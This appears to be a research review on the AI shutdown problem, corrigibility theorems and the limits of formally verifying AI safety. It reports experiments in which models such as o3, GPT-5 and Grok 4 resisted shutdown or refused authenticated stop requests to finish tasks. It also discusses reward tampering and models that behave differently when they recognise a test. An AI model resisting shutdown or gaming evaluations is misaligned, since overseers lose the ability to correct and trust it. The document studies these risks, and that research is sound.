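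Thornley's 2024 shutdown theorems don't assume that the agent wants what people want. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the main result for an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. The agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and will try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

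Most of the theorem's six conditions concern consistency. For example, the agent's preferences must be transitive, and it must plan by reasoning backwards from its later choices. The condition most open to dispute is that the agent cares only about results, so it does not mind interfering with the button in itself.

A related theorem implies that the agent is unlikely to be indifferent between a short life and a long one. If its preferences are complete and it is indifferent, even the smallest improvement to the long life makes it prefer that one. Indifference therefore requires an exact balance, as it did when c had to be exactly 10.

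Thorstad argues that the main theorem ignores how a shutdown request can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. Similarly, a shutdown request gives an AI evidence that continuing may be disastrous. An AI that cares about human preferences may then prefer to stop, and may also be averse to disobeying. Thornley argues that it is difficult to train an agent to be reliably averse to interfering with shutdown, but Thorstad replies that an imperfectly aligned agent could still care enough to heed an emphatic warning.

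Thorstad's reply is plausible for current language models, which learn a lot about human requests in training. But it doesn't help with an agent that lacks the relevant concern, and people most need an off switch for those agents. Developers can test whether a model obeys requests in many situations, but not yet whether it would care enough to obey when disobedience would gain it much more.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

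Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, tries to avoid the theorems by giving up complete preferences. Thornley wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent might prefer making five paperclips to making four in lives of equal length, but have no preference between a short life with one paperclip and a long life with a thousand.

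Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random. Thornley argues that this would not make it resist shutdown half the time, because in the real world no action settles for certain how long the agent will last. Thornley expects every action to leave some probability of both early and late shutdown, so the agent would be choosing between gambles that include the same possible lifespans.

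The next step is about whether an agent would give something up to change the odds. Suppose an ice cream shop chooses your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours. You wouldn't pay the seller to make one of them more likely. Thornley expects competent agents to behave the same way, and proves that a POST agent which does so, and meets some further conditions, will be neutral, meaning it never gives up anything it values to shift probability between different trajectory lengths.

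In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to make early shutdown less likely:

| Action | Probability of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each length, finds that allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip at both lengths, and allows it. This works even though nobody would want an agent to have this goal.

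The theorem requires that resisting shutdown never does better than not resisting at any length, and does worse at some. Thornley expects this to hold almost always, since resisting uses time, energy or computing power. But an agent could build a factory on top of its only off switch because that is the best site. Installing several switches would help with this kind of accident.

A harder exception arises when surviving an attempt to resist is evidence of the agent's power. Suppose the agent expects ten paperclips instead of two if it resists and survives. Resisting is now worse for a short life but better for a long one, so neutrality does not settle the choice. Thornley also derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its expected utility for each length and ignores how likely the lengths are. If a paperclip counts equally at both lengths, allowing shutdown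 scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so this agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting and would rarely succeed. This reply depends on what the agent believes about its own power, which the training described below does not control.

Ignoring probabilities can also make an agent perform badly. Suppose one plan is worth 10 if shutdown comes early and nothing if it comes late, while another is worth nothing if shutdown comes early and 11 if it comes late. An agent that weights both cases equally chooses the second plan even if the chance of late shutdown is only one in a thousand. *Corrigibility Transformation* makes this criticism in general terms. Trainers could give unlikely shutdown times less weight, but they would have to know in advance which times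 were unlikely.

### Training agents to be neutral

Researchers train for POST with a reward called DReST, which gives an agent less for repeatedly choosing the same length. Thornley, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tested it on simple agents with colleagues. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then used it on neural networks that collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button gives the agent more time. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices. In round i, its reward for a coin is

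λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is now the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a life of the chosen length, k is the number of lengths available, a is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is between 0 and 1. With two lengths and a λ of 0.9, an agent that chose the long life in the first three rounds gets 0.85 of the basic reward c/m for choosing it again, and 1.17 times the basic reward for choosing the short one. Since it can't remember what it chose, its best policy is to pick a length at random and collect as much as possible in that time.

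Thornley and colleagues had already proved that every optimal policy for this reward is maximally "neutral" (it chooses evenly between lengths) and maximally "useful" (it collects as many coins as possible for each length). The trained agents fell short of this, scoring about 0.75 out of 1 on neutrality and 0.74 on usefulness on 200 new grids. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0 on neutrality and 0.64 to 0.67 on usefulness, so in these small worlds the method did not make agents worse at collecting coins in the time they had.

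That measure of usefulness doesn't penalise an agent for choosing a short life in which it can achieve little. Thorstad points out that a neutral agent in such a grid will choose the short life half the time, no matter how many coins a longer one offers. If Thornley is right that real actions leave every length of life possible, such random choices should be rare outside the grids. But a neutral robot wouldn't make a detour to avoid an accident that would end its life if the detour had a drawback and no other benefit.

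The safety argument needs agents that won't give anything up to avoid shutdown, and the grid experiments do not test for this. In the first test with a language model, Cullen and colleagues found that the model chose to influence a human overseer 47% of the time after DReST training, down from 91%. The model had two options and 47% is close to chance, so it may have learned to choose at random.

A newer version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* uses a better test and two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one prompt, the model is writing a speech for a mayor and has a 60% chance of early shutdown. The speech will score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. The model can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but both scores then fall by 1. A neutral agent would decline to do this, even though it raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5.

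Before DReST training, Qwen chose to influence shutdown with an average probability of 0.62, and Llama with one of 0.42. After it, the averages were 0.30 and 0.23. Averages below 0.5 suggest that the models learned more than to choose at random, even though no training prompt contained a choice of this kind. Influencing shutdown was the most likely answer on 1% or fewer of the prompts, down from over half. But a neutral agent would never choose to influence shutdown on these prompts, so the models don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so had no downside or improved its score at every length, so it had learned a rule somewhat different from neutrality.

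### Putting deference above the task

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking an agent's goals so that it can't trade safety for performance. The paper first considers an agent that can either switch itself off and receive 0 forever, or tamper with its reward and receive more than twice the largest ordinary reward forever. An agent that maximises total reward will prefer tampering. Nayebi proves that no single reward function of the usual kind can secure all the conditions of corrigibility across every environment with these options. The theorem assumes that tampering is possible and yields more reward, so it doesn't show that a given system will get the chance to tamper.

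Nayebi's alternative has five separate components, in strict order of priority:

1. Waiting for human approval.
2. Preserving the off switch.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Having little impact on the world beyond the task.
5. Doing the task.

No gain in a lower component can make up for a loss in a higher one. Nayebi proves that the best policy for such an agent in the partially observable off-switch game is corrigible, however irrational or ill-informed the human is. The assistant with the file-deletion code, for example, would always ask. In the version where it can't describe the code, always asking lowers the average result from 2 to 1.

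An agent that values deference above everything else will unsurprisingly defer, so the more informative results concern many steps and imperfect agents. Nayebi extends the guarantee over time and to agents that the first agent creates, and shows that errors in learning the components or in planning raise the bound on the probability of failure linearly, not exponentially. If these errors cause a failure in at most one step in 100,000, for example, the chance of any failure over 1,000 steps is at most 1%. Over 100,000 steps, the bound reaches 100% and so guarantees nothing. Nayebi also proves that the probability of losing control stays below 1 by some margin, but a bound of 0.99 would satisfy that.

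To use the guarantee, developers would need to know how often a trained model misjudges whether an action preserves the off switch, including in situations the agent itself creates. The average error on ordinary data doesn't give them that rate, for the same reason it doesn't rule out reward hacking. Current training also commonly combines helpfulness and safety in one score, but Nayebi suggests using that score only for the lowest-ranked component.

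A strict ranking may also have practical drawbacks. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Designers could limit the resources it uses for checking, but they would have to decide how much safety to trade for performance.

### What deployed models do when told to stop

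Shutdown tests can show that a model fails to obey, but not that it meets the conditions of these theorems. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested by explaining how to comply, so much of the original behaviour may have come from unclear instructions.

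In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues ran a much broader test. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and let the model check whether each request carried the operator's signature. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in sessions recorded with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second benchmark. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings.

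Some models refused even after confirming the signature, often giving the unfinished task as their reason. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after such a confirmation. Thornley's theorem would lead us to expect such refusals from an agent that cares about its task and not about the request, though a model's stated reason may not be the cause of its behaviour.

Fable 5's failure rate on the second benchmark rose from 0% to 23% when it had no way to check signatures, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files that the models read. The models should have ignored these and kept working, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. A deployed agent has to work out who is asking it to stop, whereas the robot in the off-switch game always knows that the decision comes from the human.

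These experiments measure whether a model stops when told to, which is only the first of the requirements that Soares and colleagues set. An agent built with utility indifference would pass these tests but would still write software for heavy machinery that does not respond to the shutdown button.

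## Do impossibility theorems rule out certified alignment?

Shutdown tests cover only the situations that testers think of. A checker, meaning a program that reads an AI system's code and certifies that the system will never do harm, would give stronger assurance. Several theorems show that no checker can do this for every program. These theorems are correct, but people often draw much too broad a conclusion from them.

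### From halting to harm

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose one could, and call it Halt. We could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program stops when run on its own code. If Halt outputs "it stops", Contrary loops forever. If Halt outputs "it runs forever", Contrary stops. When we run Contrary on its own code, either output from Halt is wrong, which contradicts the assumption that Halt is always correct.

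Problems like this are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer to every instance in finite time. The same difficulty applies to safety questions. For any program M that can't touch the vase, we can write a new program for the cleaning robot that runs M and then breaks the vase. The robot breaks the vase if and only if M stops, so a checker that could always tell whether a program breaks the vase would also solve the halting problem.

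Henry Rice generalised this in 1953. Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. "Never breaks a vase" is such a property, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has it.

Undecidability means that no single method gives the right answer for all programs. For any one program the answer is either yes or no, so either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct algorithm for it, but the difficulty is knowing which. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote.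 A proof would show that this program is safe without contradicting Rice's theorem.

### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting argument to AI far more intelligent than people. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Their proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and then harms humans, so predicting the harm requires solving the halting problem.

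That result covers arbitrary programs. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program can simulate any Turing machine, that its input, the state of the world, can contain any program, and that it can perform at least one harmful operation. The theorem can then apply to one fixed machine across all possible inputs. If the machine runs any code in its input and does harm when that code halts, no checker can correctly determine for every input whether the machine will do harm.

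But their definition of containment requires perfectly separating harmful actions from harmless ones. A strategy that never lets the machine act, or lets it act only when someone has proved the action harmless, prevents all harm but fails the definition because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out containment in the ordinary sense of preventing harm. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI can't be contained, remarks that the proof works only for arbitrary programs.

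Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard such predictions are in practice with about 40 tiny Turing machines, each with five working states, that nobody had yet proved to run forever. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the question for all five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable, but people can still work through the cases they care about.

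The most important step in the paper is a claim about engineering, not a theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change can't be so restricted. That might be true of some useful systems and false of others.

### Trusting a successor

Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that its action is safe. It can't predict everything that a more intelligent successor following the same rule would do, so to build one, it needs the general principle that any action T proves safe is in fact safe.

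A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic from proving that everything it proves is true. If such a system T proves the statement "if T proves X, then X", then T proves X. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can establish that its proof of a statement would guarantee the statement's truth only when it can already prove the statement.

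The proof uses a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then X". Suppose T proves L. The proof can be checked within T, so T also proves that it proves L, and from these two facts it proves X. By the trust principle, X is then true. This reasoning can be carried out inside T, so T proves that if T proves L, then X. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore X. An AI that could prove the trust principle for every action could therefore prove that breaking the vase is safe, by taking X to be that claim.

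The obstacle applies to blanket approval in advance. If the successor provides a proof that a particular action is safe, the first AI can check it and reach the conclusion for itself. Checking each proof is little help if the successor has to act quickly or without supervision.

A version of Löb's theorem still holds when proofs are limited in length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this version to study a program that cooperates if it can find a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies of the program meet and the length limit is large enough, both find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem leads to trust here because each copy's cooperation depends on finding that proof.

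Researchers have found several partial ways around the obstacle:

- *A weaker successor.* An AI that reasons in a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation then reasons in a weaker system than the last.
- *A restricted successor.* *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, or limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.
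- *A different logic.* *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form self-referential sentences, and offers two logics that avoid this.
- *Approximate trust.* *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact self-verification and asks only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system which weighs arguments without requiring proofs might be able to trust itself, but this is hard to investigate until someone has a clearer design for one.

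Related work looks for properties that "tile", meaning that an agent with the property will choose only successors that also have it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends a tiling theorem to agents that can't perfectly predict their successors' best choices. Prediction error carries over into the result without growing, but the agent may still have a reason to change itself unless learning shrinks that error towards zero.

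This obstacle matters for a proposal in which an AI improves itself and certifies every new version by proof. It doesn't apply directly to today's language models, which don't choose actions by proving theorems.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that a method for certifying alignment can't have all three of these properties:

- *Soundness:* it never certifies a misaligned system.
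- *Completeness:* it never rejects an aligned one.
- *Tractability:* its running time grows no faster than some power of the system's size.

The claim covers all verification methods and requires each one to handle every system in a broad class on every possible input. One part of the argument is about computation. Verifying ordinary feedforward networks is NP-hard, so no efficient method handles every case unless P = NP. For architectures that can simulate any program, verification is undecidable. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models can't simulate any program, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision.

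The other part is about evidence. A tractable method can try only finitely many inputs, and an aligned system and a misaligned one might give the same output on every input it tries. In Agarwal's example, a system takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give different outputs only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06, so a method that tries no input in that range can't tell them apart.

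However, a method that reads the system's parameters can just look up θ. Agarwal's definition gives the method the whole system, but the proof assumes that it only tries inputs. Even trying inputs is enough in this example, since a single trial at x = 0.05 gives the right verdict for every θ except 0.05. To prove that testing must miss some aligned systems, Agarwal places the boundary in a gap between the inputs tried, but a tester would normally know the boundary before choosing inputs. Nobody can tell whether a network with billions of weights is aligned just by looking them up, so certifying one may well be as hard as Agarwal believes, but this part of the argument doesn't prove it.

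### No complete rulebook

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. Under its rulebook, the gatekeeper can approve or forbid a program only with a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle asks whether such evidence exists for every program that follows a rule and for every program that breaks it.

| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every compliant program? |
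|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Anyone can record a program opening the safe, but no finite record can show that it never will. The theorem covers all rulebooks of this kind and all programs, running with no time limit, in a language that can express any computation. For the rule about the safe, the theorem involves only one input, so restricting the inputs wouldn't help.

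Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a harmless program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for a certificate in which the rulebook approves that same program, and opens the safe if it finds one. A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program can't approve this one, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, each unapproved program was less than 1,000 characters longer than its checker.

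If every program must stop after T steps, a checker can always find out what a program will do by running it for T steps. But no checker that is always right can take much less than T steps in every case, because a program could then run the checker on itself and do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Pérez-Acle then tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the longest unsafe programs, which had 24 instructions. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Programs that defeat a long test are rare unless somebody writes them to do so. That is reassuring if the assistant merely makes mistakes, but not if it can work against the checker and has a reason to.

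### Systems that change themselves

A self-improving system needs a gate that decides which changes to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can accept all improvements and nothing else. For any gate, the proof constructs a new version of the system that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The theorem applies to gates that must judge every possible pair of current and proposed programs, and a similar result covers gates that decide partly at random. A gate that rejects the constructed version loses one improvement but does no harm.

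Moser and colleagues show that the guarantee holds again if the gate scores each program over a limited time and chooses from a finite list of proposals. However, it then covers only the limited-time score, and they construct a series of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the true one.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies the problem statistically. A gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes lets through about ten in every thousand, so the total grows without limit unless the error rate keeps falling. In the cases covered by the paper's impossibility theorem, a gate strict enough to limit the total also accepts hardly any good changes. The paper gives constructive results for other cases.

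*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the strongest claim about self-modification. Its theorem concerns a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every starting program whether applying the rule leaves its safety status the same. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can be certified to stay safe.

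An example in the paper shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer on every input, and the rule removes all its answers except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe now can be certain that its next version won't be. But no algorithm can always decide whether the program was safe to begin with.

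The theorem also does not cover rules that never make a safe program unsafe. For example, a robot might rewrite its cleaning routines every night but be unable to change the component that blocks fast cleaning near the vase. If that component is enough to protect the vase, people can prove that the vase is safe even though the robot keeps changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety question is decidable for one fixed, finite system, though the calculation may be far too long to carry out.

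### Tests that a system can recognise

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers two policies that behave identically in a finite test but differ elsewhere. No method of scoring the test can tell them apart. This follows almost immediately from the assumption that two such policies are possible. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result about evidence from inputs and outputs, so looking inside the system might still help.

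The problem is more serious if the system can recognise a test. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The trained model behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

The paper also gives a more useful bound. Let I be the information that the system's observations give about whether it is in a test or in real use, assuming the two are equally likely beforehand. Then the probability of any action can differ between test and use by at most

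√(2I).

If I is 0.005 (measured with natural logarithms), the difference is at most ten percentage points, which is far too much for a catastrophic action. Testers can lower the bound by making tests look more like real use, but a realistic test can still miss a rare situation.

### Building a program together with its proof

Rice's theorem also implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly. Yet programmers have written sorting programs and proved them correct. They chose programs that they could reason about, so they didn't need a method for judging all programs.

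Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI from a finite set of components proved to have a property, combined only by operations proved to preserve it. Developers could build infinitely many systems this way, and each would have the property by construction. For example, each layer of a feedforward network does a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers is guaranteed to halt.

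To guarantee more than halting, Melo and colleagues add a judge, a function that takes a system's input and output and returns true or false. If the judge rejects an output, a filter replaces it with a default that the judge accepts. As long as the system and the judge always halt, every final output is one the judge accepts, whatever the network has learned. For instance, if an output has to be a number between 0 and 1, the filter can replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

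This fully answers the claim that undecidability makes provably safe AI impossible. The programs that defeat a checker do the opposite of what it predicts, and developers don't have to build or accept such programs. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might turn into, and that no algorithm can provide this in general. But developers can limit what the system turns into, though this also limits what it can learn.

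### What if the system is trained?

Developers choose a neural network's architecture and a training process, which then searches for weights that score well. Nobody writes those weights together with a proof. The architecture may guarantee that the network halts, but a network that halts can still be harmful. Melo and colleagues concede that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned.

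It doesn't make the check practical either, because a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Reasoning about the weights might make it unnecessary to try them all, but the computation needed to verify networks is a separate problem.

Developers can put a filter around a trained network, but any guarantee then depends on the judge. Defining a function that recognises whether a piece of advice will hurt someone is much harder than checking that a number lies between 0 and 1, and if the output is a program, Pérez-Acle's gatekeeping problem applies to the judge. Developers can train a judge on examples, as they do with the classifiers that screen the outputs of some language models, but they then have no proof that the judge is correct.

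Judging outputs one at a time also isn't enough for an agent that acts repeatedly. A judge might approve ten messages, each containing one harmless-looking character, that together reveal a password. Melo and colleagues also warn that even if a model always halts, a system that runs it in a loop might not. One of their remedies is a counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of steps, which works whatever the model has learned. Another is a utility function with a penalty that grows over time until stopping is always better than continuing. This works only if the trained agent maximises that function, which training does not ensure.

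The proofs can therefore cover the parts that people write, such as filters, counters and limits on access, but not the trained network. How much safety this gives depends on whether those parts can prevent the harm without any analysis of what the network is doing.

### What remains achievable

Developers can restrict the inputs that a certificate covers. Agarwal trained a very small network that was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A sound verification method certified this for up to 49% of the square's area but not for 64% or more. The network was only about 95% accurate, so it may have output less than 0.5 in places, in which case the whole square could not have been correctly certified. A partial certificate is useful if something else keeps inputs inside the certified area.

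If running time is limited, the gatekeeper can run a program in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and block a forbidden operation when the program attempts it. This avoids the need for prediction, but a machine must be able to recognise the forbidden operation as it happens. The method would therefore work for stopping a program from opening a safe, but not from giving subtly bad advice.

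Random testing can support probabilistic claims without a proof or a complete search. If a system passes 3,000 independent random tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%, since a system with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. This bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests, and only if the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

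A gatekeeper can also refuse anything that nobody has proved safe. The eBPF verifier does this for small programs that extend the kernel, the central part of an operating system. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its safety, and the gatekeeper only has to check that proof. However, this approach also blocks some safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's experiments with tiny finite models, a crude rule that refused any model containing the forbidden operation accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

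Refusing the rest may do little harm, because a gatekeeper needs to accept only the programs that people want to run. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can always reach a verdict, accept every required program and reject every forbidden one exactly when some decidable set contains all the required programs and no forbidden ones. Such a set is easy to find for simple programs that load a number and return it. For an AI that does open-ended work, developers would first have to specify the behaviour they require, and then find a way to prove that it is safe.

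## Can safety be proved relative to a mathematical model of the world?

A gatekeeper can check a program against a rule about opening a safe by examining the program alone. If an AI controls a power station, the safety of an action also depends on how the power station responds, so the gatekeeper needs a world model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build a framework around this requirement. Besides the AI itself, a guaranteed safe system has three parts:

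- The *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, including every effect that matters for safety.
- The *safety specification* sets out which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI can be any trained network. It proposes an action, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if it comes with a certificate, which here is a proof that the action meets the specification. As with proof-carrying code, the gatekeeper only has to check the proof, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, which may be the AI itself. Checking each action also removes the need to prove anything about the network's weights.

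Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if people managed to build it. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Bottom level | Levels in between | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
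| Specification | 0: none | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 1: improvised tests; 6: a search that would cover every case if it ran forever; 9: a proved bound on the probability of failure | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

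The levels don't measure feasibility, and nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above, which must at least quantify how much a finite search has left uncovered. Ordinary tests and automated searches for bad behaviour reach levels 1 to 5. Designers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling its sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

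### A controller for a power grid

Suppose an AI decides when a grid's batteries charge and discharge. The grid should run at 50 hertz (Hz). Its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand.

In a much simplified world model, every correction takes a second to work. Let x be the current deviation from 50 Hz, and y the deviation we expect in a second's time from the corrections already under way. Unplanned changes in demand and wind add a disturbance d. If the AI now orders a correction u, then

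next x = y + d

next y = y + d + u.

The model restricts d to between −0.05 and 0.05 Hz but assigns no probabilities within that range. The specification requires x to always stay between −0.2 and 0.2 Hz.

Meeting the specification now isn't enough. If x is 0.19 and no correction is under way, a disturbance of 0.05 takes the frequency out of bounds before the AI can do anything about it. The certificate therefore needs a smaller region that the grid never leaves. Here we can use all the states in which y is within 0.15 of zero, and have the gatekeeper admit a correction only if y + u is within 0.10 of zero. The proof has two steps:

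- If y is within 0.15 of zero, the next x is within 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, as the specification requires.
- If y + u is within 0.10 of zero, the next y is within 0.15, so the grid is still in the region and the same argument applies a second later.

If the grid starts in the region and an admissible correction always exists, the grid stays there forever. Such a correction always exists if the batteries can shift the frequency by 0.05 Hz, because a backup controller can then always push y towards zero by up to that amount.

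Now suppose that electricity is cheap, y is −0.06, and the AI proposes to charge the batteries fast, which lowers the frequency by 0.08. That would bring y + u to −0.14, so the gatekeeper blocks the proposal and the backup controller acts instead. The gatekeeper allows slower charging, with a u of −0.03. Its check doesn't depend on why the AI made either proposal.

A real grid has too many interacting variables for anyone to find the region by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme on these methods, Ammann suggests training a neural network to represent the certificate. The certificate might be a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, as a pendulum's energy does under friction. Searching for such a function can take a lot of computation, but checking one takes much less.

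If a large power station fails and d is 0.3, the proof no longer applies. The designers could have allowed for larger disturbances, but this quickly reduces the AI's freedom. If d can reach 0.10, the only admissible correction is to cancel y exactly, and beyond 0.10 no controller can meet the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also want a monitor that compares observations with the model and hands control to a backup system when they don't match. The backup might disconnect some customers. But the monitor would detect the failed power station only after the frequency had moved.

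Doubt about the model also builds up over time. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of 1 in 10,000, that confidence is 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000 steps, which would take less than three hours at one step a second. They suggest authorising an AI for a limited time and then verifying it again. This helps if each renewal uses new evidence about the model.

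### Is proof the only path?

The physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a stronger claim before they helped write the framework. Their paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They want software to carry proofs of its own safety, and hardware that runs only software with such proofs. Drones, DNA synthesis machines and AI chips would all check proofs before acting.

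Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful programs people deploy in this way will mostly not be neural networks. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and other AI tools would turn those algorithms into ordinary code that people could verify. They expect no loss of performance, because they think the advantage of neural networks is in learning rather than execution. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing library, doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the things machine learning does best.

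Tegmark and Omohundro argue that there is no path to safe AI other than proof. They start from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find and exploit.

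This argument holds for a chip that the axioms describe completely, although the proof might be too long for anyone to find. It doesn't carry over to a world that the axioms describe only in part. A vase bolted to its shelf won't fall, but nobody can prove that from axioms that omit the bolts. Omissions can also make a proof worthless. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The argument is a good reason to want proofs wherever a complete description is available, but it doesn't show that every other safeguard must fail.

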